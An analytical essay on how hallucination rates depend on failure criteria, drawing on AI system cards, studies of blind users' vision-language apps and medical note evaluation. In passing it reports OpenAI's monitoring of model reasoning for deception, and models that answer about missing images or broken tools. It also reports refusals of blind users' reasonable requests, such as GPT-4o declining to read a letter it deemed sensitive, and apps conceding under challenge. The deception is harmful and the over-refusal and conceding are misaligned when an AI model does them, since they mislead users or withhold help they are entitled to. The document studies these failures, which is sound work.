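Anthropic's tests of factual hallucination resemble SimpleQA. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. On a set called 100Q-Hard, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%. If all the remaining answers were wrong, wrong answers make up 27% of all questions, 31% of those attempted and 68% of those not answered correctly. Anthropic also used ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. A model may know such a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the fact was missing from its training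 data.

Anthropic has a separate category, "input hallucinations", for cases in which a model proceeds as if it had a tool or piece of context that is missing. OpenAI tests for similar behaviour but classifies it as deception. It removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. In the GPT-5 card, o3 did this 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. When the web search tool was broken, the deception rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI writes that earlier models "would hallucinate" in such situations, but it doesn't include any of these failures in its hallucination rates.

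The hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking depends heavily on where this boundary falls. OpenAI found that the model answered questions about missing images 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and 54% of the time when the requirements were looser. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the model following the format instead of abstaining. Under Hong and colleagues' missing-detail rule, these answers would presumably count as hallucinations. A reader could then truthfully say that the model hallucinates less than 1% of the time or more than half the time, based on different tests from the same document.

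OpenAI's deception figures also include some things that most people would call hallucinations. OpenAI monitored GPT-5.2 Thinking's written reasoning and estimated that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. It counted invented facts and citations as deception, along with answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. An invented citation could therefore count towards the hallucination rate, the deception rate or both, depending on whether a grader checked it against the web or a monitor flagged the invention in the model's reasoning.

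### Before comparing two published rates

Claude Fable 5.2's rate of about 57% on AA-Omniscience and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of under 1% in five areas tell a buyer nothing about which model is more reliable. One is a share of the hard questions that a model failed to get right, and the other is a share of claims in ordinary answers with web search. To compare two rates, a reader needs to know:

- what counts as an error, including whether minor errors, unsupported claims and answers about missing inputs count
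- what the total is: all questions, attempted questions, questions not answered correctly, claims or responses
- how the evaluator treats abstentions, partial answers and hedged answers
- how the evaluator chose the prompts, and in particular whether they come from earlier models' failures
- which version of the model was running, with which tools and how much reasoning
- who or what did the grading, against which reference, and how often people agreed with the result

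If evaluators published the numbers of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, anyone could calculate all three of the SimpleQA rates and choose the one that fits their purpose. For longer answers, evaluators would also have to publish the number of claims in each response and how many were false, with major errors marked separately. Someone who needs every claim in a legal memo to be correct could then count the memos with at least one false claim, without assuming that errors are independent.

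## What counts as failure when a blind person asks about a photograph?

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use vision-language models to find out what is in a can, a letter or a frying pan. They take a photograph with a phone, ask a question about it and listen to the answer, a task researchers call *visual question answering*. The photographer often can't see that the picture is blurred or that half the label is out of the frame, and usually can't check the answer by looking. An answer can be useless or dangerous to this person even if every claim in it is true. Evaluators therefore need a *failure criterion*, a rule for deciding when an output has failed in a particular use. This criterion may be broader or narrower than a definition of hallucination.

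### Questions the photograph can't settle

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents 31,173 questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The questions came from VizWiz, an app released in 2011 that sent each photograph and spoken question to crowd workers and other helpers. The most common question was "What is this?"

For the dataset, ten crowd workers in the United States wrote a new answer to each question. They could also reply "Unsuitable Image" if the picture quality was too poor, or "Unanswerable" if the picture didn't contain the answer. Gurari and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if at least half of the workers gave one of these replies. By this definition, 28.63% of the questions were unanswerable, including "What type of pills are these?" and "Who is this mail for?"

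For these questions, abstention is the right response and a specific answer is a failure. Hong and colleagues use the same rule for their artificial clocks without hands. Unlike those clocks, which show no time, a real letter has an addressee, so a model could guess the name correctly and still be counted as wrong under the VizWiz label.

The label applies to one photograph, though, and the user can take another. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people spend ten days using Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes a photograph and then answers questions about it. About 5% of the 363 exchanges remained unanswerable, and another 10% became answerable only after the user sent more pictures. When a model can't answer from a picture, it should therefore say so and explain how to take a better one.

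### What BLV people report

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI to identify products such as food and toiletries. Respondents rated how often they encountered five kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that lacked critical information had the highest mean rating (3.82), followed by captions that were partly correct (3.32), inaccurate (3.24) and padded with extra wrong details (3.01). Wholly invented captions had the lowest (2.66).

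These ratings cover only errors that people noticed. Someone who wants to know the flavour of a yogurt can tell at once when a caption omits it, but may never find out that a caption got it wrong. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never check product captions with a sighted person, so the survey could understate inventions compared with omissions. It still shows that omissions, which most definitions of hallucination exclude, are a regular nuisance. One respondent wanted the colour of a lipstick and got everything on the label except that. Another needed to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones, and the app identified it only as meat.

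Small errors can also matter more than absurd ones. An app mistook green beans for spark plugs, an error unlikely to fool anyone for long. But another respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. The respondent thought getting the wrong product would probably have meant an injection of Benadryl, an allergy drug.

As reported, the mistake was in the safer direction, since someone who believes that pears are peaches will keep them away from the husband. The dangerous mistake is to call peaches pears. A count of false claims gives both mistakes the same weight. Suppose that the can does hold peaches, and that the respondent asks what is in it:

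| Answer | False claim? | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|
| "Canned pears" | yes | the husband may eat peaches |
| "Canned fruit" | no | the user still doesn't know whether the can is safe |
| "The picture is blurry" | no | the user knows not to rely on it, but not what to change |
| "The label is cut off. Turn the can to the left." | no | the user can try again |
| "Canned peaches on a marble worktop" (the worktop is wooden) | yes | the user has the answer |

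Under Liu and colleagues' rule that one false claim makes an output a hallucination, the first and last answers are hallucinations and the other three are not. But for this user, the last answer is a success and the second is a failure.

Blind users know the third answer well. About two thirds of those who answered Garg and colleagues' question on the subject said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. One complained that reporting a bad photo isn't enough, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it", and many users have been blind since birth. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) heard the same from 14 users of Be My AI. The app told one of them that her picture was blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, which she didn't know how to do.

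### Twelve kinds of failure

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of failure types. It tests whether models can grade answers written for blind and low-vision users. The test uses good answers to questions about video clips, into each of which a model has inserted one or two failures of known types.

The table gives their twelve types. The last column shows which would be hallucinations under Mickus and colleagues' annotation guide, whose definition covers anything the image contradicts or doesn't support, but not omissions.

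| Type | What goes wrong | Hallucination under the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity or attribute error | wrong object, quantity or condition | yes |
| Spatial error | wrong position or direction | yes |
| Text or detail error | misread text, or a small critical detail overlooked | only the misreading |
| Evidence omission | important visible information left out, or no warning that the view is unclear | no |
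| Step error | steps missing or in the wrong order | only the wrong order |
| Unjustified inference | a guess presented as fact | yes |
| Internal contradiction | two statements that conflict | yes |
| Safety violation | risky advice, or a necessary warning left out | only if it includes a false claim |
| Non-actionable guidance | advice too vague to follow | no |
| Failure to clarify | no request for a better picture or more information when the scene is unclear | only if the answer is also unsupported |
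| Redundant output | repetition or irrelevant content that delays the answer | no |
| Truncated output | an answer that stops before the essential part | no |

Four of the twelve types fall outside the guide's definition, and four more fall partly outside. Liu and colleagues' formal test would miss more, because a guess that nobody can check is unknown rather than false.

Checking a list of claims isn't enough to catch unsafe advice. An evaluator can check the claim "The path ahead is clear" against the video. "Keep walking" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but it could also send someone into an obstacle. Leaving out a warning about the obstacle could do the same, even if the response contains no bad advice.

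Another failure that Xie and colleagues' participants described is vague guidance. One of them was doing a nine-piece puzzle and asked Be My AI about the piece that belonged in the centre. It replied that the piece was square, which was true of that piece but also of many others.

Redundancy matters more in speech than on a page because a listener can't skim as easily as a reader. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study, the median user typed or dictated 10 words per exchange, and the system's median response was 160 words long. Be My AI also gave a general description before the user could ask anything. A participant looking for her keys said this gave her "a bunch of information that I did not want".

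Shortening the description would make omissions more likely, so an evaluator can't sensibly penalise redundancy and omission without some idea of what the user is trying to do.

*VIABLE* defines failure to clarify in two ways. Under the full definition, an answer fails if it doesn't suggest another picture or ask for clarification. Under the instructions given to the grading models, an answer fails if it is definitive when the image is blurry or ambiguous. A bare "I can't tell" therefore fails only under the full definition. The complaints about camera guidance support the full definition.

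Zhao and colleagues based the list on earlier studies of assistance for BLV people and on known weaknesses of models, so it is less closely connected to users than its subject suggests. Only two BLV people took part in their own work, in a pilot that compared revised answers. Because the failures were planted, the benchmark can't measure how often each type occurs in real use.

Some of these failures are hard to grade automatically. GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the seven grading models, identified a single planted failure 52.6% of the time, even though it was allowed to name two types. It was particularly weak on omissions, contradictions and failures to clarify. A grader can look for an invented object by checking each object in the answer, but to find an omission it has to work out what the answer should have included.

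### How blind people catch errors

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 totally blind people and one with low vision about how they check an app's output. Many start by testing the app where they already know the answer. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell.

Participants also use touch and hearing. When an app suggested a package was an ice pop or ice cream bar, one participant could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another can often tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the can. For important matters, participants ask a sighted person they trust, and some compare several apps or devices, though this doesn't always settle the question. Two apps gave one participant conflicting descriptions of a room, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat, and the participant was unsure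 whether either was there.

A participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of a work phone. When the participant called the number to check it, the call went to the school counsellor.

These checks work when an error conflicts with something the person knows, feels or can try out. In a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, one participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and was told February 2024. She rejected the answer because she "knew it couldn't be that old." She probably wouldn't have noticed a date that was wrong by three days. A few participants in the same study accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were hard to verify. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with common foods in which blind and low-vision people noticed only half of an object recogniser's errors.

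The form of the answer can matter too. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind people explore a picture by touch, layer by layer. Its users became more sceptical of AI errors than people who only had captions.

An error's severity should therefore depend partly on how easily someone can notice it. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study found it hilarious when an app said their cat was a rattlesnake. A respondent in Garg and colleagues' study became suspicious about a problem with medicines only because the prescriptions were taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Zhao and colleagues' list would classify both a cat mistaken for a rattlesnake and pears mistaken for peaches as entity errors.

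A user who notices an error may not be able to get it corrected. Be My AI described a participant's white cane as a "hiking pole", and repeated this when the participant asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane. The app apologised when the participant with the wrong extension number objected, but an apology is poor evidence about the number, because a model may also concede when the user is wrong. Asking again is one of the few checks available to someone who can't see the picture, so a criterion for this use should cover how the model responds to a challenge. *VIABLE* grades single answers, so it can't test this.

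### What the person wanted to know

In one exchange that Xie and colleagues found on social media, a user sent Be My AI a picture of eggs in a frying pan. The description was accurate and detailed but left out whether any shell had fallen in, so the user had to ask. A sighted cook would see a piece of shell without asking. Whether the first description failed depends on whether the evaluator judges it by what the user had asked, when the user had not yet asked anything, or by the likely reason for photographing eggs in a pan.

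Naik, Potts and Kreiss (2023), in *Context-VQA*, measured how much the setting changes what people ask. They showed 55 crowd workers pictures, or only AI-written descriptions of them, and named the kind of website where each appeared. The workers then wrote questions for someone who had only the description. Pictures on travel sites drew twice as many "where" questions as average, and those on social media drew 2.8 times as many "who" questions. If a picture shows a person with a suitcase, a shopper will want details of the suitcase, while a friend on social media will be more interested in the person.

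The differences between settings were larger when the workers had only the description. This suggests that context matters more to people who can't see the picture, but the evidence is indirect because the pictures came from websites and the workers were not blind people asking about their own photographs. Someone who needs to know what is in a can has a more pressing purpose than a crowd worker inventing a question about a suitcase.

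People asking spoken questions in VizWiz sometimes state their purpose, as when someone asks which of two bags would be appropriate for a gift. The purpose is much less clear when someone photographs a can and asks, "What is this?" "A can" is a true answer, and an evaluator has to assume some ordinary purpose, such as cooking, to call it inadequate.

People with the same purpose can also want different things. Be My AI tends to add remarks about mood, for example that a cat looks peaceful and happy. One of Xie and colleagues' participants thought she might prefer only the facts. Another liked such remarks about her dogs, as long as she could change them. Such a remark could be an unjustified inference on Zhao and colleagues' list and still be welcome to the user.

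### What a criterion built on the question can hide

A response can cause harm even when it answers the question correctly, and the harm can fall on someone other than the user. Privacy is the clearest case. Before releasing VizWiz, Gurari and colleagues removed about 31% of the 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share. About half of the removed questions had fewer than two words. Most of the others, roughly 15% of the original total, were removed because the pictures might reveal private information, such as faces, prescriptions or addressed mail. Publishing those pictures would have put people at risk, but without them the dataset is a poor test of whether a model misreads a prescription or reveals someone's name.

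Blind and low-vision (BLV) people do photograph such things. More than 45% of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 BLV people an app running GPT-4o for two weeks, and 16.5% of the diary entries contained sensitive content. The app read out one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to answer another participant's questions about gender and eye colour. It also tried to answer when text was unreadable.

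Reading out the letter may not have been a failure. A blind man needs someone or something to read his own post, and an app may be more private than a neighbour. But the same output would be a breach of privacy if the letter belonged to a colleague. Both cases are correct in a hallucination count, and Zhao and colleagues' list has no type for disclosing private information or refusing a reasonable request.

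A score based only on whether the user's question was answered correctly can also miss wrong descriptions of people. Be My AI mistook one person's hidden ponytail for short hair and got their gender wrong, and it called someone else "an old woman" because of her grey hair. Seeing AI, a similar app from Microsoft, described the Apsara dancer on a Cambodian participant's T-shirt as an animal. If the user had asked only whether a seat was taken or what colour the shirt was, each of these descriptions could have accompanied a correct answer, and the insult to the person or culture would not have affected the score.

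Errors in unrequested details can mislead the user later. Be My AI reported an object behind one woman. She looked for it, found nothing, and had to ask someone to confirm that the picture showed nothing there. Unrequested details are also part of the app's value. One user said it described "things that I didn't even know were there". Scoring only the requested answer would miss the invented object, while counting all false claims would include it.

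## How do the measured harms change under criteria made for blind users?

Measuring how often a vision-language model gives blind and low-vision people wrong or useless answers does not show how often those answers hurt anyone. The error rate itself also depends on what counts as a failure. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues published a count for each kind of answer in their diary study, so readers can test this by adding up the counts in different ways.

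The 20 participants used the study's app, VisionPal, between October and December 2024. When someone took a photograph, GPT-4o described it in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it. The study collected 551 entries, each with a photograph, its description and any conversation that followed.

### Accurate descriptions, unreliable answers

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues graded each description by counting its hallucinations, which they define as information "without matching visual evidence". A description scored 3 if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had more than one. Of the 550 scores they report, 505 (91.8%) were 3s, 41 were 2s and 4 were 1s.

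GPT-4o did much worse when people asked questions. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that the photograph contained enough information to answer 549 of them. GPT-4o answered 311 of these (56.6%) correctly and in full. Its answers to 22.2% contained something false, and it abstained on 10.8%.

Most of this gap probably comes from the task rather than the criterion. A model that describes a packet of pasta in one sentence can keep to what is obvious, but someone who asks how long to cook the pasta needs the model to read the small print. A single sentence also gives the model few chances to make a mistake.

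Still, the grading of the descriptions ignores omissions. If a box of tablets is in the picture, "a box of medicine" scores 3, whether or not the user needed the dose. One participant wrote that using the app "just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!" Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, but this isn't a failure rate, because the researchers kept the descriptions short partly to encourage questions.

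The same team had run a similar study with an older captioning system, in which 101 of 316 descriptions (32%) got the top score. The rise from 32% to 91.8% doesn't show how much the descriptions improved, because the older study used a different standard for the top score. A description had to match how a person would describe the scene, so it could fall short by leaving things out. Some of the improvement is certainly real, since users' average satisfaction rose from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5.

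### Adding up the answers again

The researchers sorted the answers to the 549 answerable questions into seven groups. A *partly correct* answer leaves something out but contains nothing false, such as a list of only some of the colours in a shirt. A *partly incorrect* answer mixes true and false information, such as cooking instructions with the wrong temperature. The other groups are correct answers, incorrect answers, abstentions, replies that ignored the question, and technical failures where no reply arrived.

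The table combines some of these groups. The text column covers questions about words, numbers, symbols and diagrams, and the last column is the difference between the other two.

| | All answerable questions | About text | About anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct | 346 | 64 | 282 |
| Incorrect or partly incorrect | 122 | 54 | 68 |
| Abstained | 59 | 28 | 31 |
| Ignored the question or sent no reply | 22 | 10 | 12 |
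| Total | 549 | 156 | 393 |
| **Share with a false answer** | 22.2% | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| **Share without a correct or partly correct answer** | 37.0% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| **False answers as a share of answers given** | 26.1% | 45.8% | 19.4% |

If only false content counts as failure, GPT-4o failed on about a third of the questions about text. If a response must also give the user at least part of a correct answer, the model failed on 92 of 156, or 59%. Both figures use the same judgements by the researchers, so the difference comes entirely from the failure criterion.

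The extra 38 failures are mostly abstentions, although these photographs contained the answer. GPT-4o usually refused because it treated the text as sensitive. A refusal that leaves someone's letter unread is harmful, but less so than a misread dose of medicine. The 59% therefore measures how often the app failed to help and would be misleading as a measure of danger.

Other criteria are reasonable too. Someone who needed every detail would also count the 35 partly correct answers as failures, for a total of 238 failures in 549 questions (43.4%). Someone comparing models might leave out the 18 technical failures, because they don't measure GPT-4o's ability to read a photograph. Without them, 185 of 531 questions (34.8%) got no correct or partly correct answer.

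These rates exclude the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photographs, because the researchers didn't grade the replies to them. GPT-4o's rate of false or invented answers across all 626 questions would be 19% if it abstained on all 77 and 32% if it invented an answer to each.

A false answer can also be somewhat useful. One man asked about the order of the buttons above his seat on a plane, and the inaccurate answer still helped him begin to make sense of the controls. To count such cases, the researchers would have had to record whether people managed to do what they wanted, as well as whether the answers were true.

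### Users trusted the app

Participants rated how much they trusted the information in 446 of the entries. The average was 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "trustworthy". Only 26 ratings (6%) were 1s or 2s.

Comparing the 6% with the 22.2% of false answers doesn't show whether people trusted most of the false ones. Each rating covers a whole entry, including the description, which was usually accurate, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report separate ratings for the entries with false answers. They report that low ratings typically came from people who discovered the error straight away. For example, one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

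Many of the errors in reading text would be much harder to catch. The app gave wrong addresses, cooking times and doses of medicine, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. A blind user couldn't tell from the feel or sound of the packet that the app had misread the dose.

An older experiment provides more direct evidence about trust. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 600 questions from the VizWiz dataset. The answers came from six models and from people experienced in describing images for blind and low vision (BLV) users. Twenty BLV people and 20 sighted people then rated a selection of answers by the human describers, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini.

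Blind and low-vision (BLV) raters found the answers from all three sources plausible, scoring them 0.84 out of 1 on average. Sighted raters who could see the photographs rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from the other two sources. In interviews, BLV raters said that plenty of detail made an answer seem more likely to be right, while expressions of uncertainty made it seem less likely. Users may therefore trust a model that admits doubt about a blurry label less than one that confidently invents the brand.

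### A label with three parts

Because so many questions are about packaging, it matters whether a model can identify a product precisely. Garg and colleagues' survey found that missing details were the most frequent problem with product captions. They also tested four models on 1,859 photographs taken by blind people. A caption passed only if it named the product, brand and variety, such as Great Value light red kidney beans, though minor spelling mistakes were allowed. Four researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one.

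The good photographs had no noticeable faults. The poor ones had at least one, usually blur, bad framing or rotation. The table shows the share of captions that passed.

| Model | Good photographs (729) | Poor photographs (1,130) | Poor photographs with several faults (670) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
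| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

A failing caption isn't necessarily a hallucination. One photograph showed a pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name out of the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi, so all four made a false claim. For a badly framed bag of Tide Pods, Llama's caption mentioned Tide and detergent but not pods. This is mainly an omission, which could matter to someone about to do the washing.

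GPT-4.1's pass rate was 23.6 percentage points lower on the poor photographs than on the good ones. Garg and colleagues used the same strict rule for both sets, so a change of rule can't explain the difference. But the rule may be harder to satisfy when a picture is poor, because blur makes small print, such as the flavour, unreadable before it hides a large logo. A more lenient rule might therefore have produced a smaller difference.

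The published figures set only wide limits on how much a more lenient rule would change GPT-4.1's scores. The model failed on 1.5% of the good photographs and 25.1% of the poor ones, so its score could have risen by at most 1.5 points on the good photographs and 25.1 points on the poor ones. If, for example, 100 of the 284 failing captions for poor photographs had named the right product and missed only the brand or variety, a rule that required only the product would give a pass rate of 83.7% on those photographs. The fall from good to poor photographs would then be about 15 or 16 points. Garg and colleagues mention that many failing captions were partly right, but they don't give a score under a more lenient rule.

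The two sets also contain different products. About 47% of the good photographs show rounded labels, such as those on cans, compared with 29% of the poor ones. In a statistical model that allowed for rounded labels and large panels of text, blur, bad framing and rotation each still greatly reduced the odds of a correct caption. Image quality therefore matters, but the study does not show how many of the 23.6 points it accounts for and how many depend on the strict rule.

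The test may also score a cautious app too low. The researchers instructed the models to avoid vague language, and a caption that contained only a request for a better picture would have failed. On the other hand, they left out photographs in which people couldn't identify the product. Real users take those too, and an app that guesses would do worse on them than on the photographs tested.

### When should a model decline?

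VizWiz's crowd workers had labelled 230 of the 600 questions in Huh and colleagues' collection unanswerable. GPT-4V abstained on 82% of these and Gemini on 14%. The human describers abstained on 57%, so they answered 99 supposedly unanswerable questions.

Some of those 99 answers may have been guesses, but the "unanswerable" label may also be wrong. The crowd workers wrote quick, short replies, while the describers spent about four minutes on each question. Huh and colleagues found that in many of the disputed cases, a few crowd workers had also given an answer. An evaluator who counts every answer to an "unanswerable" question as an invention will therefore penalise some good answers.

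About a third of GPT-4V's abstentions were on questions that the crowd workers had considered answerable. A reply counted as an abstention if any sentence in it expressed an inability to answer, even if another sentence offered a guess, for instance that the colour suggested a jar of pasta sauce. Under Mickus and colleagues' annotation guide, a guess like that could count as a hallucination if the picture didn't support it.

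Small open models still rarely abstain unless told to. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine of them on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of which were labelled unanswerable. With ordinary instructions, the five models with detailed results abstained on 11% to 25% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers then added an instruction about abstaining and changed how the models choose words so that the instruction would keep its full effect.

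The results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, show that which version is better can depend on the criterion. The table's counts of declined questions are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary version | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 27 of 166 | 129 of 166 |
| Answerable questions declined | 1 of 346 | 88 of 346 |
| Credit for answers only | 37.5 | 27.6 |
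| Credit for answers and justified abstentions | 42.8 | 52.8 |

The adjusted version loses about ten points if only answers earn credit and gains about ten if justified abstentions earn it too. It declines 102 more of the questions it should decline, and also 87 more that it could have answered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also report a score that gives nothing for an abstention and subtracts a point for an answer that earns no credit. The model's score on this measure rises from −6.6 to 5.0.

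Someone checking tablets would probably prefer the adjusted version, but someone sorting T-shirts by colour might find it maddening, because it refuses a quarter of the questions it could answer and a wrong colour does little harm.

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, found the same tension in video. They tested seven open models on 882 questions they had written about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Another language model graded the answers, and the scores are averages out of 100.

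The models scored between 56.0 and 78.2 on descriptive questions, such as the colour of a pair of sandals, but only between 7.7 and 17.7 on questions about things that weren't in the video. The right reply to the second kind was that the video didn't contain enough information, but the models usually gave a definite answer, such as "Amazon" when someone asked what was written on a parcel. LLaVA-Video scored highest on descriptive questions and lowest on questions about absent things, so a buyer who looked only at the descriptive score would choose the model most likely to invent things. Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped some a little, but others began declining questions they could have answered.

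A count of invented details would reveal little about these models' other weaknesses. Karamolegkou and colleagues read 100 captions that their two best models wrote for culturally specific images. About a third were accurate but generic, and left out details such as the name of a symbol or a well-known figure. The models scored between 52.2 and 69.8 at recognising ordinary objects, but only 20.8 to 44.2 for objects made for BLV people. One model called a liquid level indicator, which alerts a blind person when a cup is nearly full, a measuring cup.

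Accuracy also depends on the language of the question. PaliGemma had the highest accuracy on VizWiz questions in English, 75.6%, but only 16.9% when the researchers translated the questions into 34 other languages. One model read a book's title correctly when asked in English but said the question couldn't be answered when asked in Greek. The Greek reply might not count as an error under a rule that covers only false statements about the picture.

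### Warnings that nobody asked for

A blind person walking down a street can't ask about every obstacle, because they don't know where the obstacles are. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test released in July 2026, includes this problem. It has 761 videos, 530 of them from visually impaired people who share their recordings online. In the other 231, trained annotators acted out situations in which a user needs step-by-step guidance.

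The test has three tasks. In *proactive reminders*, the model must warn the user at the right time, without being asked, about things such as steps, obstacles and a covered camera. In *question answering*, it answers a question using only what the video has shown so far. In *guided interaction*, it gives instructions over several turns until the user has reached a goal, such as finding an object. Scores run from 0 to 100.

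| Model | Reminders | Question answering | Guided interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 25.2 |

A model that stayed silent throughout the reminder task would make no false claims, so its hallucination rate would be zero, but it would never warn the user about a hazard. GPT-5's reminder scores were 26.2 for stairs, 18.9 for obstacles and 8.7 for pedestrian traffic lights. Each score combines whether the model gave a warning in time with whether the warning was correct, so 8.7 doesn't mean that it missed 91% of the lights. The scores do suggest that doing well at answering questions is little evidence that someone can rely on a model while walking.

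Guided interaction can also fail when the model says nothing false. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe a model that is supposed to help someone find an object but only tells them to "pick it up", which would be fine for a person who can see where the object is.

The overall score depends heavily on the weight of each task. A simple average of GPT-5's three scores would be 45.5, well above the published 28.8, so reminders must count for much more than the other tasks. That weighting may suit a walking aid, but it makes the overall score a poor guide for someone who mostly wants to read letters. GPT-5 also graded the answers for question answering and guided interaction, including its own, so its small lead in those tasks is not very reliable.

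### From errors to harm

All of these figures measure errors or missing help. For an error to cause harm, the user usually has to act on it and lose something as a result. For one kind of error, the expected harm each time someone asks a question is roughly

chance of the error × chance that the user acts on it × average loss when they do

The diary study estimates only the first of these quantities. Suppose that two apps each give a false answer to 35% of questions about text, about the rate in that study. One makes absurd errors, and users act on 1 in 50 of them, while the other makes plausible errors, and users act on half. The second app causes 25 times as many mistaken actions at the same error rate. When an app omits something, the loss can come from the user's failure to act, such as not stopping before a flight of steps.

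People's accounts show that some errors have consequences. In the diary study, a wrong seat number caused a participant confusion and inconvenience while boarding a plane. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents used a lotion after an app named the wrong variety, and didn't know it had left a white cast on their skin until someone told them. The mouldy cheese was a near miss because a friend was there to look at it. These accounts show how harm can happen, but not how often, and people are more likely to remember striking cases.

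To measure harm, researchers would have to find out what people did after each answer and what happened next. A sighted person could check the photographs later, so that the count included errors the users hadn't noticed. The researchers would also need to compare the results with what people might do without the app, such as ask a neighbour, guess which can holds the soup, or leave a letter unopened. An app that misreads one label in ten could still reduce harm if people guessing by touch would be wrong more often. The comparison would also have to include refusals and omissions, since they can waste time or force someone to show a private letter to a neighbour.

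Serious injuries are probably rare, so a study would need a great many uses to measure them. If researchers observe n independent uses and see no injuries, the highest injury rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

3 ÷ n

With 551 uses, this is about 1 in 180. To rule out an injury rate above 1 in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 uses without an injury. The diary entries came from only 20 people, so they aren't fully independent, and we could infer even less from them than the formula suggests. The researchers had also, responsibly, told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app. So even a complete record of injuries would have been a poor guide to what happens when people use such an app without that advice.

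The scores don't measure how well current models perform, either. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 2.7 points on reminders, 6.3 on question answering and 8.2 on guided interaction, but there is no good way to predict later models' scores from those gains.

Harm may fall less than the error rate does, because people may check an app's answers less as it gets better. One participant in the diary study gradually stopped cross-checking answers after they had repeatedly turned out to be right. If a new model makes half as many errors but its users act on twice the share of them, the number of mistaken actions stays the same.

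## What counts as failure in medicine, law, speech transcription, software agents and fiction?

Blind users need failure criteria that fit their tasks, and so do doctors, lawyers and others who rely on AI at work. Their criteria differ because they check outputs against different references and worry about different mistakes.

### Notes of a medical consultation

After an appointment, a doctor writes a note for the patient's record, and programs can draft it from a recording. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners (GPs) checked notes for 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, the GPs listened to the recording and corrected five notes, four by programs and one by the doctor who had held the consultation. They listed every incorrect statement and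 omission, and marked an error as *critical* if it would lead to medico-legal liability.

In the examples in the GPs' instructions, writing that a patient has opened his bowels 16 times a day instead of six is a critical error. Naming the wrong kind of restaurant for his takeaway or leaving out that he lives with his wife and children is not critical.

The reference here is the recording. The programs worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes such as "watery stole" for "watery stool", so a note could agree with the transcript and still be wrong about the patient. Checking the note against the transcript would measure faithfulness, but the next doctor needs to know what the patient said.

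On average, the programs' notes had 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the doctors' notes. Most of the errors in both sets of notes were omissions, which a hallucination count would usually miss. Current models are much stronger than these programs.

When Moramarco and colleagues sorted the GPs' comments, they used "hallucination" only for details that nobody had mentioned, such as the patient being "at home and in a private place". They used "incorrect statement" when a note said that the brother had diabetes instead of the mother, an error that seems more likely to affect the patient's care. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) also counts hallucinations, other incorrect facts and critical omissions separately.

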